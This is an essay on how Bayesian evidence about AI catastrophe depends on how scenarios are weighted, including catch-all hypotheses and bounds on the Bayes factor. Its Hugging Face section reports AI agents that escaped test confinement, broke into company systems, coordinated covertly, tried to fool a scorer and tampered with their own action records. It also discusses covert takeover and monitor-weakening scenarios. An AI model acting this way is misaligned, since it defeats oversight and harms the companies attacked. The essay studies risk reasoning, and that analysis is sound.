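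Any scenario that a definition of "catastrophe" leaves out becomes part of its denial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 10% probability to AI killing everyone, 10% to a permanent AI-backed dictatorship and 80% to a good outcome. Researchers find that current models reliably obey their operators, which this person considers 30%, 90% and 60% likely in the three cases, respectively. If the dictatorship counts as a catastrophe, the finding has a probability of 60% under both catastrophe and its denial, so the Bayes factor is 1. If only extinction counts, the Bayes factor is 30% divided by about 63%, or 0.47, even though the person's beliefs about the world are the same.

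### The ways catastrophe might not happen

People who list the ways AI could cause a catastrophe seldom list the scenarios in which it doesn't. "AI does not cause a catastrophe" covers at least four scenarios, and each resembles some kind of catastrophe in its early stages.

| Scenario without catastrophe | What one would expect beforehand | Catastrophe that could look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment proves easy | AI behaves well as it becomes more capable | Covert takeover, misuse |
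| People see faults and correct them | Misbehaviour, followed by repairs that last | Takeover after warnings |
| Capabilities stall | New systems improve less and less | Accumulating harm from the AI that already exists |
| Governments stop development | Public alarm, bans and inspections | War to keep a rival from building AGI |

Even if alignment is easy, a catastrophe could still happen, because people could misuse obedient systems or gradually lose their influence to them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an evolutionary model in which humans preferentially restore aligned AI after failures. This preference can favour alignment, but as AI becomes more abundant, the degree of alignment that best helps AI reproduce may be too low to sustain the human population. "Alignment proves easy" therefore belongs in the denial of "AI catastrophe"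 only with a further condition, such as "and people keep enough power to use it well".

The case for correction has some historical support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that human evaluators have so far been able to spot signs of misalignment and penalise them. More broadly, Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that worsens the danger and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and push back, as they have with earlier technologies.

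Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice and coordinate. They reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that AI-equipped security forces could stop protests before they had any effect. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people would still have leverage by the time they wanted to use it. Opposition also might not be peaceful, since Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict.

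A stall in AI progress would rule out a superintelligent takeover. *The Economics of p(doom)* calls the future without transformative AI "more of the same" and assigns it no existential risk from AI. But Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis doesn't require a superintelligence, so on her account some of the danger would remain.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) uses "red line event" for a possible catastrophe whose expected cost is high enough to make a regulator prohibit or delay AI. Frightening evidence makes a ban or delay more likely, so someone who expects governments to respond well should expect some frightening evidence even in worlds that turn out fine.

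The denial also includes futures in which AI makes people safer than they would be without it. *Why They Disagree* found five speakers who argued that superintelligent AI would solve other threats to humanity, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

### The catch-all

Both lists are incomplete. AI might cause a catastrophe in a way nobody has described, or something nobody has thought of might prevent one. Philosophers of science call the undescribed part of a hypothesis the catch-all, a term associated with Abner Shimony's 1970 work on scientific inference. "AI catastrophe" and its denial each have a catch-all, and the averaging formula needs a weight and a likelihood for each.

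A person can at least guess the catch-all's weight, perhaps from how often earlier lists of dangers turned out to be incomplete. Its likelihood is harder to estimate. With a covert takeover, we can reason from the mechanism to the evidence. A system that is hiding its goals would try to pass its tests, so a pass is likely. The catch-all gives us no mechanism to reason from, because it is itself a bundle of scenarios that nobody can name, let alone weight.

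Shimony recognised that a catch-all is too indefinite to give evidence a definite probability. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, wrote in 1990 that its likelihood was intractable, because working it out would mean predicting the future course of science. Sober makes the same point with Eddington's eclipse observations. General relativity predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight by a certain angle, and Newtonian physics, on the usual calculation, predicted half that angle. Each theory therefore gives Eddington's measurements a fairly definite probability. But their probability if general relativity is false depends on every other possible theory of gravity, including those nobody has invented, and on how probable each one is. Sober therefore thinks the observations support general relativity over Newton's theory, but he does not claim that they support it over its negation.

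### Comparing only the named theories

To avoid the problem, Salmon proposed comparing only theories that someone has stated. The catch-all then drops out, because it affects only P(E), which cancels in the odds form of Bayes' rule.

This works, but it answers a narrower question. Suppose the two scenarios are covert takeover and "people see faults and correct them", and the evidence is that a new model passes a long series of honesty tests without a fault. Using invented numbers, suppose this result has a probability of 60% if a covert takeover is coming and 20% if people will see faults and correct them. The Bayes factor is then 3 in favour of covert takeover. If a reader began with 2% on covert takeover, 20% on visible faults and correction, and 78% on everything else, the odds of covert takeover against correction rise from 1:10 to 3:10, whatever "everything else" contains.

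The probability of a covert takeover also depends on how likely the clean test results are in the remaining 78%. If they have a probability of 10% there, the probability of covert takeover rises from 2% to about 9%. If they have a probability of 90%, it falls to about 1.6%. The factor of 3 is correct in both cases, so readers can't tell from it alone whether to worry more or less about a covert takeover. They can learn even less from it about catastrophe as a whole, since the other 78% contains further catastrophes and further ways to avoid them.

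Salmon was mainly interested in how scientists choose between theories, and his proposal is reasonable for that purpose. A physicist who needs a theory of gravity can use the best one available and change it later. Some decisions about AI are similar. A laboratory dividing its budget between looking for hidden goals and repairing visible faults can use a comparison of those two scenarios. But a government deciding whether to allow development at all needs the total probability of catastrophe, so it can't ignore the catch-all.

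An analyst could assume that a list of scenarios is complete and calculate from it, but the result would hold only if the true scenario is on the list. According to Kulveit and colleagues, most discussion of AI risk has focused on misuse and on abrupt action by misaligned systems. A list of only those two would leave gradual disempowerment in the catch-all of unlisted scenarios.

### Catastrophes nobody has listed

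Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to shrink the catch-all. They divide catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that God alone knows. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and cost. Then the first group writes another. Each round moves an event from the unimagined category to the imagined one.

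The idea comes from an existing American programme on terrorism insurance, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, though no such attack had ever happened. The scenario writers and the underwriters are deliberately kept separate, so that underwriters can be sceptical of a story they didn't write and give it a low probability if it is frightening but implausible.

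In their model, an analyst who skips this exercise underestimates the risk. Suppose a catastrophe that other people have imagined has a 2% chance each year and would cost $100 billion, an expected loss of $2 billion a year. An analyst who notices only a quarter of such risks through casual thinking misses $1.5 billion of that loss on average. These figures are invented, but the calculation follows the paper's formula.

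Carpenter and colleagues note that even a careful analyst's estimate covers only events that have been observed or imagined. They write that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes. They also warn that a group that has imagined many catastrophes may become overconfident and underestimate what remains unimagined, while someone who has never tried to imagine any may assume that this remainder is very large.

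The procedure could also help in working out a Bayes factor, though the paper doesn't discuss this. A story with definite steps shows what people might observe before the disaster, so it turns part of the catch-all into a scenario whose likelihood people can debate. But the procedure starts from catastrophes. Some of its stories include a point where somebody could have intervened, but no comparable group is writing down the unlisted reasons why things might go well, so the catch-all inside "no catastrophe" stays about as vague as before.

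Unlike a car bomb, a misaligned AI could learn which dangers its overseers have imagined and prepared for, and might then choose a method they haven't prepared for, as Carpenter and colleagues note. They suggest keeping some of the stories secret from such systems, which would make it harder for researchers to share them.

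## How can the same AI evidence count for catastrophe on one weighting and against it on another?

Suppose a laboratory reports that its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) took unauthorised actions on outside companies' computers during testing. Two readers agree on how probable this report is in every scenario they consider, and both start with a 10% probability of catastrophe. After reading it, one reader's probability falls and the other's more than doubles. These numbers are illustrative.

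### Two readers of one report

Both readers divide catastrophe into three scenarios and the absence of catastrophe into three more. The report is unlikely before a covert takeover but very likely before an open one, which follows visible warnings. In the scenarios without catastrophe, the report is very unlikely if alignment proves easy but likely if people will see faults and fix them.

| Scenario | Probability of the report | Reader 1's weight | Reader 2's weight |
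|---|---|---|---|
| *Catastrophe* | | | |
| Covert takeover | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Open takeover | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Gradual loss of control | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| *No catastrophe* | | | |
| Alignment easy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Faults seen and fixed | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Capabilities stall | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The averaging formula gives each reader a likelihood for catastrophe and one for its denial:

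Reader 1: (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68

Reader 2: (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.66 / 0.26 = 2.54

Starting from a prior of 10% (odds of 1:9), Reader 1 ends at 7% and Reader 2 at 22%. Reader 1 thinks a catastrophe would probably come without warning and a good future would involve a lot of visible trouble, so seeing trouble slightly lowers their probability of catastrophe. Reader 2 thinks a catastrophe would probably follow visible trouble and a good future would involve little of it, so the same evidence raises theirs.

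The report would count in favour of catastrophe for Reader 1 if Reader 1 adopted either set of Reader 2's weights alone. With Reader 2's weights for the denial of catastrophe, the Bayes factor would be 0.34/0.26, or 1.31. With Reader 2's weights for catastrophe instead, it would be 0.66/0.50, or 1.32.

The readers disagree less about the individual scenarios than their totals suggest.

| Scenario | Reader 1, before and after | Reader 2, before and after |
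|---|---|---|
| Covert takeover | 7% → 3% | 1% → 0.7% |
| Open takeover | 2% → 3% | 7% → 19% |
| Gradual loss of control | 1% → 0.8% | 2% → 3% |
| Alignment easy | 18% → 4% | 54% → 18% |
| Faults seen and fixed | 54% → 78% | 18% → 42% |
| Capabilities stall | 18% → 11% | 18% → 18% |

For both readers, the report favours open takeover and "faults seen and fixed" over the other four scenarios, but it hardly separates these two, since 0.8 divided by 0.7 is only 1.14. Only open takeover is a catastrophe, so both readers learn a lot from the report about how AI is developing but little about whether it will end well.

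### The attack on Hugging Face

Something like this happened in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several models got around the controls that kept them off the internet while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, investigated independently with the safety group Redwood Research and found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation were communicating through an unauthorised message board.

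Most of the 700 or so agents in the Hugging Face attack were looking for information that would help them fool an automated scorer. They had already found a way to work out the answers to their test, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI says its version of the scorer did not make this check, so the effort could not have improved their results. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed the agents were trying to steal the answers.

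The six likelihoods in the example are for a one-sentence report, and the details of the real case would change them. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for its public products. When it later ran the same kind of test with its standard instructions and software for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. This finding is more probable if developers can fix such faults than if they can't. OpenAI also reports that one of its teams had noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May, but that the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. They unknowingly cleared the board when they rebuilt the affected system, and agents had set up a new board by 8 July. These details make the same case look more like the lead-up to an open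 takeover, in which people see the warnings and fail to act.

The evidence in the example is also a laboratory's report of the behaviour, not the behaviour itself. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, asks whether OpenAI came forward only because law enforcement was already investigating, and how many similar incidents have stayed secret. A reader who thinks laboratories usually hide such incidents should lower the probability of a report in every scenario, though not necessarily by the same proportion.

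### Who became more worried

People who commented on the attack did not publish their scenario weights, so matching their conclusions to scenarios takes some guesswork. But most gave reasons, and those reasons depend on what they think the lead-up to a catastrophe would look like.

Many saw the attack as a warning of worse to come. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls it the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels of agency and intelligence. In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, says the attack should make people take loss of control seriously. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that efforts to align models are falling behind the models' abilities, and that a model that can escape its confinement will soon be able to do much more.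 All three expect visible trouble before a catastrophe, as Reader 2 does.

Cotra's reading is more alarming and fits the six scenarios less neatly. She thinks that, compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Jack Clark of Anthropic quotes her assessment in his newsletter, *Import AI 471* (2026), under the title "Why Hugging Face worries me". She imagines that agents could soon set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into it and weaken the monitoring that might expose them. As the company handed over more of its work, the hidden operation could gain control of the company, and eventually of governments and armies that depended on its systems.

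This takeover begins with visible misbehaviour and becomes covert later, when it matters most. Reader 1 gave the report a probability of only 0.2 under covert takeover because they pictured systems that behave well until they can win. Suppose Cotra persuades Reader 1 that half of covert takeovers would follow her route, and that the report has a probability of 0.8 in those cases. The average for covert takeover rises to 0.5, and Reader 1's Bayes factor rises from 0.68 to 1.10. Reader 1 would then count the attack as slight evidence for catastrophe without having changed the weights of the original six scenarios.

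### Who became less worried

The most common optimistic reading assumes that people will see faults and fix them. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compares the incident to testing cars after removing the seatbelts and airbags, then concluding from the injured dummies that cars are inherently unsafe. He adds that new technologies nearly always bring risks, which usually become apparent quickly. OpenAI's later tests with its safeguards on give the comparison some support. Unlike cars, though, the agents worked together to interfere with the test, and hidden faults are harder to fix. Cotra reports that agents tried to manipulate the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied contained commands disguised as other commands.

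Pueyo (2026), in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, lists more reasons for concern than for reassurance, yet says his probability of doom has "probably shrunk" because people are finally reacting. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that the same letter led Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, to raise his estimate of humanity's chances by several percentage points. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, found the attack alarming but thought it might jolt society into acting.

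The attack and the response to it are separate pieces of evidence, and one can raise the probability of catastrophe while the other lowers it. Suppose a serious response has a probability of 60% if people will see and fix faults, and 30% in each of the other five scenarios. Reader 2's probability of catastrophe rises from 10% to 22% after the attack, then falls to about 15% after the response. It should also end at about 15% if Reader 2 learns of both at once. If Reader 2 reports a single Bayes factor for "the Hugging Face incident", listeners need to know whether it includes the response.

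Others were reassured because the agents' misalignment was not the kind they would expect to lead to a takeover. A contributor to *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI*, a LessWrong discussion from July 2026, calls the short-sighted misbehaviour in this case "definitely less scary" than ambitious long-term goals would be. The philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that there was no evidence of the agent resisting shutdown, and says that Hugging Face's intervention ended the matter. OpenAI's timeline contradicts his second point, since its agents were still breaking into the company's own systems on 19 July. His first point is reassuring mainly to people who expect a catastrophe to come from AI that cares about its own survival, and should matter less to someone worried about 1,200 agents that will attack a company for a test score.

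The economist Tyler Cowen apparently took comfort in how little damage the attack did. Alexander replies that if forecasters warn of a hurricane and the first cloud brings only light rain, nobody should conclude that the hurricane will be mild. A small first incident is about what we'd expect from a danger that grows, so its smallness is little evidence against such a danger.

Newport and Alexander both thought the attack should hardly change anyone's mind, but for very different reasons. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, Newport describes a model that found a quirky but rational way to reach the goal it had been given, as language models often do. On this view, the incident is evidence of careless testing. Alexander considers it a textbook case of misalignment, but so predictable that he finds it hard to imagine the worldview of people who updated on it. If an event is nearly certain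 in every scenario someone takes seriously, its Bayes factor is close to 1 however they weight those scenarios. Newport and Alexander could therefore report the same Bayes factor even though they interpret the attack very differently.

### Does present evidence fit doom and safety equally well?

*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* (LessWrong, 2026) argues that these disagreements will last. It calls a probability "canonical" if reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence, would all give roughly the same value. The chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical even though nobody has seen such an impact, because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it. The paper argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, for two reasons.

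The first is what the post calls evidential screening. Another year without a catastrophe is about equally likely under a theory in which AI kills everyone later and one in which it never does. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, so everyone keeps their prior. The post claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would make no difference.

The post's claim is too strong in general. If a theory gives AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the probability of a thousand quiet years is about 1 in 23,000, so those years would strongly favor a theory with no such danger. The claim holds only for a doom theory that makes the quiet years as probable as its rival does, for instance by placing all the danger beyond a level of capability that AI has not yet reached. Such theories exist, and covert takeover is close to one, but most people's idea of catastrophe also includes scenarios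 with earlier signs.

A commenter on the post objected that the everyday world already contains more than enough information for an ideal reasoner to overcome any prior about AI. The author replied that the amount of data doesn't matter if both theories predict it equally well. That is correct, but that they do so has to be shown for each piece of evidence. Our two readers do not predict the laboratory's report equally well. Averaged over all six scenarios, Reader 1 gave it a probability of 48% and Reader 2 gave it 30%, so the report favours Reader 1's whole set of beliefs over Reader 2's by a factor of 1.6. A third person who had trusted both equally would now lean towards Reader 1, though their probability of catastrophe would still rise from 10% to about 13%.

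The second reason is differential screening, in which one event moves two frameworks in opposite directions. The post imagines that a company's new model finds a large number of zero-day exploits, which are security flaws that the software's makers don't know about. In a framework it associates with Yudkowsky, capabilities are outrunning control, so the risk goes up. In one it associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the event is a warning that prompts regulation, and the risk goes down. (The author stresses that these frameworks are hypothetical and don't represent either man's full views.)

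The post explains where such frameworks come from by comparing them to programming languages. An idea that takes one line in one language may take a thousand in another. A standard mathematical treatment of simplicity gives shorter descriptions higher prior probabilities, so if a takeover by deceptive AI has a short description in one framework and a long one in the other, the two frameworks will give it very different priors. The length of the program needed to translate between the languages limits how much those priors can differ, so the post does not conclude that any probability is as good as any other.

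Its mathematical appendix supports a narrower conclusion about the Bayes factor. For any two fully specified models, the likelihood ratio is the same in both languages and only the prior odds differ. Two frameworks that accept the same models and likelihoods can therefore update in opposite directions only on bundled hypotheses, because each framework averages the models with its own weights. Our two readers do this even though they share the same concepts and vocabulary.

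The post treats the gap between two frameworks as a random walk, with some observations widening it and others narrowing it. If the steps are equal in size and more than half of them widen the gap, the frameworks diverge permanently. But each report also changes readers' weights, so their reactions to the same kind of evidence change over time. Suppose four laboratories publish similar reports that are independent given any one scenario.

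| Report | Reader 1's Bayes factor | Reader 2's Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.68 | 2.54 |
| Second | 0.81 | 1.56 |
| Third | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| Fourth | 1.09 | 1.18 |

By the fourth report, both readers are updating in the same direction and by similar amounts. They have nearly ruled out the quieter scenarios, so each new report mostly tests open takeover against "faults seen and fixed", and they agree on how well it fits each. But their probabilities of catastrophe are 6% and 39%, further apart than after the first report. The post is right that more data doesn't guarantee agreement, at least when the data don't distinguish between the two surviving scenarios.

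It recommends that people with rival frameworks agree in advance on an observable event that would precede a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources. They must also agree on which way the event would move them, which is harder. Many pessimists had predicted that an AI would break out of a test environment, and when it happened, Pueyo counted it as a success for their theory, while Hanania thought the case for optimism was being undersold. The readers in the example agree on every likelihood but still disagree on the direction, so they would need to discuss their weights before choosing the event. A better event for them might be a second attack that uses a weakness OpenAI says it has repaired, which is much more probable if a takeover is coming than if repairs last.

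### Are doom stories unfalsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a harsher criticism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which targets Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They say that a theory can't be tested if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI and none about earlier systems. They add that the millions of people who use AI every day rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone, though such plotting is what the theory "would most naturally predict". Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

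In the cookie example, a poisoner and a generous colleague would both bring cookies, so the cookies favour neither hypothesis. We dismiss the poisoner because poisoners are rare, which gives that hypothesis a low prior. The two sides disagree about whether hostile AI is similarly rare. Yudkowsky and Soares think their argument about how training shapes goals makes hostile AI the expected outcome. Barnett and colleagues think the argument is weak because it relies on a comparison with evolution, which could influence human motives only indirectly through genes, while training adjusts an AI's whole network. Their essay does therefore address the theory, although a commenter on a copy of it objects that they accept only empirical evidence. If the theory is sound, it supports a high prior, and a record of friendly behaviour need not lower it much.

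Barnett and colleagues also dispute the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares do offer. The book's online appendix lists cases such as models cheating on programming tasks, blackmailing people in tests and flattering users as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues say that all of this behaviour is recognisably human. The same argument could apply to the Hugging Face attack, where Cotra saw agents press one another to sacrifice their own results for the group "in a very human way". But people with human drives have started wars and built dictatorships, so a powerful AI with such drives could belong to either bundle.

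How much the complaint about missing predictions matters depends on which catastrophe is meant. The absence of takeover plots counts strongly against a theory that expects weak AI systems to try to take over and fail. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply on LessWrong, S.K. argues that AI systems would be unlikely to try unless they knew they could succeed. If so, we would expect to see no plots from weak systems. Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute who wrote the reply to the blogger's 2.6% estimate, takes a similar view. He thinks no existing AI is aligned and that models look friendly mostly because they're too weak to do real harm. He says researchers do find misbehaviour when they look for it, but that he wouldn't believe the models were aligned even if everything seemed fine.

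Harms may still be letting the evidence count, becoming slightly less worried when a model behaves well but remaining very worried. The rules of probability only forbid becoming more worried whatever happens. A person's prior has to equal the average of the probabilities they could end up with, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. So if the laboratory's report would raise a reader's probability of catastrophe, its absence has to lower it.

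| | If the report appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1, starting at 10% | 7% | 13% |
| Reader 2, starting at 10% | 22% | 5% |

For each reader, one of the two outcomes counts against catastrophe. A pessimist who never states any weights can avoid this. When agents attack a company, the pessimist talks about takeovers with visible warnings and reasons like Reader 2, raising the probability of catastrophe to 22%. When testing goes smoothly, the pessimist talks about systems that hide their goals and reasons like Reader 1, raising it to 13%. Each step looks like a correct use of Bayes' rule, and the likelihoods never change. But the pessimist changes the weights after seeing the evidence, so either outcome raises the probability. I think this is the strongest version of Barnett and colleagues' complaint about an unfalsifiable theory "that only ever explains data after the fact".

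It does not apply to every pessimist. Astral Codex Ten points out that *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, predicted that training models to complete long tasks would give them goals based on success at those tasks. An attack meant to improve a test score fits this prediction well. That fit doesn't show that the rest of the scenario is right, because people who expect developers to see and fix faults could have made the same prediction.

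Optimists can change weights after the fact too. An optimist can reason like Reader 1 after an attack and lower their probability of catastrophe to 7%, or reason like Reader 2 after a quiet year and lower it to 5%. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep AI safe by finding problems and patching them, as they say OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. On that view, a well-behaved model shows that the patches work, and a badly behaved one shows developers what to patch next. To avoid treating both results as reassuring, they would have to say in advance how many failed patches, or how serious an attack, would make them more worried.

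## How far can the weights move the ratio?

The two readers of the laboratory's report agreed on every likelihood but got Bayes factors of 0.68 and 2.54 because they used different weights. Other weights would give other ratios, but only between a lowest and a highest value that we can calculate from the likelihoods. Sometimes both values are on the same side of 1, and then everyone who accepts the likelihoods must agree on which hypothesis the evidence favors.

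### The lowest and highest possible ratio

A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest number in it or higher than the highest. Suppose the evidence has a probability of at least a_min and at most a_max in every catastrophe scenario. The weights wᵢ are never negative and they sum to one, so

Σ wᵢ × P(E | Sᵢ) ≥ Σ wᵢ × a_min = a_min

The same argument with a_max shows that the average can't exceed a_max. If b_min and b_max are the lowest and highest likelihoods among the scenarios without catastrophe, the average for that bundle lies between them too. The Bayes factor is smallest when its numerator is as low as possible and its denominator as high as possible, and largest in the opposite case:

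a_min / b_max ≤ Bayes factor ≤ a_max / b_min

In the six-scenario example, the likelihoods for the catastrophe scenarios were 0.2 for covert takeover, 0.8 for open takeover and 0.4 for gradual loss of control. For the other scenarios, they were 0.1 for easy alignment, 0.7 for "faults seen and fixed" and 0.3 for a stall in capabilities. Depending on the weights, the Bayes factor therefore lies between 0.29 (0.2/0.7) and 8 (0.8/0.1). Someone who starts with a 10% probability of catastrophe could end anywhere from 3% to 47%.

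A reader would get a ratio of 8 only if they were certain that any catastrophe would be an open takeover and any good future would be one where alignment is easy. Hardly anyone believes that, but the likelihoods alone don't rule it out.

If every catastrophe scenario makes the evidence more probable than every rival scenario does, then a_min is greater than b_max, the lower limit is above 1, and the evidence favors catastrophe whatever the weights. Suppose governments abandon an agreement to inspect AI laboratories, and someone judges this at least 50% likely in every catastrophe scenario and at most 40% likely in every other. The Bayes factor must then be at least 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. If the likelihoods run from 0.5 to 0.9 in the catastrophe scenarios and from 0.1 to 0.4 in the others, the upper limit is 9, so a reader who starts with a 10% probability of catastrophe could end anywhere from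 about 12% to 50%, depending on the weights.

The test also works in reverse. If even one catastrophe scenario makes the evidence less probable than one rival scenario does, a reader who puts nearly all their weight on those two will count the evidence against catastrophe. The laboratory's report fails the test because it is unlikely before a covert takeover and likely if people will see and fix faults. The lowest possible ratio is 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, without the covert takeover scenario, and 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, without "faults seen and fixed". It rises above 1, to 1.33, only if both scenarios are removed.

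### When readers agree on some of the weights

Both readers give every scenario between 10% and 70% of its bundle's weight. If readers can agree on those limits, the ratio's range shrinks from 0.29–8 to 0.54–3.3.

Each percentage point of weight moved from covert takeover to open takeover raises the average likelihood by 0.006, so the average is highest when no more weight can be moved. Open takeover then has its maximum of 70%, covert takeover has its minimum of 10%, and gradual loss of control has the remaining 20%, which gives an average of 0.66. Swapping the weights on open and covert takeover gives the lowest average, 0.30. For the scenarios without catastrophe, the limits are 0.20 and 0.56, so the extreme ratios are 0.30/0.56 and 0.66/0.20. If we drew the permitted weights as a shape, these weightings would be at its corners. The extremes are always at corners when the weights have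 limits of this kind, so an analyst only has to check a few cases.

A small table can also show the ratio for weights between the extremes. In this table, gradual loss of control and a stall in capabilities are each fixed at 20% of the weight in their respective bundles, and the other weights vary.

| Weight of open takeover | "Faults seen and fixed" at 10% | at 40% | at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.50 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
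| 40% | 2.40 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| 70% | 3.30 | 1.74 | 1.18 |

The ratio equals 1 when the weight of "faults seen and fixed" is about 17 percentage points higher than the weight of open takeover. Readers with a smaller gap should become more worried, and readers with a larger one less worried. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, suggest that statisticians publish the Bayes factor for a wide range of weights, for example as a contour graph, so that readers can find their own weights and see how much the choice matters.

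Readers who won't commit to percentages may still agree on how to rank the outcomes by probability. Suppose they agree that open takeover is the most probable kind of catastrophe and covert takeover the least, and that easy alignment is the most probable good future and "faults seen and fixed" the least, with ties allowed. The weights least favourable to catastrophe are then equal weights on both sides, because shifting weight towards covert takeover or "faults seen and fixed" would break the agreed order. Equal weights give a ratio of 0.467/0.367, or 1.27, so the agreed order is enough to keep the ratio above 1, though it could still be as high as 8. Under the opposite order, the ratio could be anything from 0.29 to 1.27, so it could favour either side.

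### Room for unlisted scenarios

So far, we have calculated the bounds as if the six scenarios were the only ones. To allow for possibilities we haven't described, we can add a catch-all with its own weight and let its likelihood be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose Reader 2 reserves 20% of the no-catastrophe bundle for unlisted good futures and divides the other 80% as before. The named scenarios gave the report an average probability of 0.26. If x is its unknown probability in the unlisted futures, the Bayes factor is

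0.66 / (0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × x)

The ratio is 3.17 if x is 0 and 1.62 if x is 1. Reader 2's probability of catastrophe therefore rises from 10% to between 15% and 26%, compared with 22% when the list was treated as complete. Reader 2 can say that the report should worry them, but not exactly how much. The report should still worry them for any catch-all with a weight below 54%.

If unlisted catastrophes also get 20% of their bundle, Reader 2's range widens to 1.29–3.5, which is still entirely above 1. The same two catch-alls turn Reader 1's 0.68 into a range of 0.45–1.18, which includes 1, so Reader 1 can no longer tell whether the evidence is reassuring.

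A catch-all matters most when the evidence looks strongest. Suppose a report is certain in every catastrophe scenario and so unlikely in every named no-catastrophe scenario that the ratio from the named scenarios alone is in the thousands. If 20% of the no-catastrophe bundle is unlisted, and the report might be certain there too, the denominator could be as high as about 0.2, so the reader can only be sure that the ratio is at least about 5. In general, if the catch-all has weight c, the reader can't guarantee a ratio above 1/c, however strong the evidence is. To guarantee a ratio of 100, the reader would have to be 99% sure that the list of no-catastrophe scenarios is complete, or have some argument that the report is also unlikely in the unlisted ones.

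Describing part of the catch-all narrows the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give the example of a newly discovered disease, which doctors can then treat as an explicit hypothesis for a patient's symptoms. Suppose someone describes a new kind of good future that deserves half the weight of Reader 2's catch-all, and judges the report 50% likely in that future. Only 10% of the bundle then has an unknown likelihood, and the range shrinks from 1.62–3.17 to 1.84–2.56.

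### Bounds in statistical testing

Statisticians have used bounds like these since at least 1963, when Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage applied them to a common test. For example, a researcher measures the effect of a drug and compares "no effect" with "some effect". "No effect" is a simple hypothesis, called a point null, while "some effect" is a bundle of scenarios, one for each possible effect size. The measurement's standard error is known, and z is the number of standard errors between the result and zero.

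The best-fitting alternative is that the true effect equals the measured effect. The data are exp(z²/2) times as probable under this alternative as under the null, and no weighting of the alternatives can give a higher ratio. At z = 1.96, where the p-value reaches the usual 5% threshold, the ratio is at most 6.8.

Berger and Sellke showed how much lower the maximum is when the weights must meet reasonable conditions. The table converts their results into the highest possible Bayes factor for "some effect".

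| Permitted weights | Result with p = 5% (z = 1.96) | Result with p = 1% (z = 2.58) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 6.8 | 28 |
| Same for positive and negative effects | 3.4 | 14 |
| Same, and never higher for a larger effect than for a smaller one | 2.4 | 8 |
| A normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on zero | 2.1 | 6.5 |

The second row is half the first because half the weight has to go to effects in the wrong direction, which predict the data very badly. The third row resembles the agreement about order in the AI example, and its proof is similar. The extreme case spreads the weight evenly over all effects up to a certain size and puts none on larger ones.

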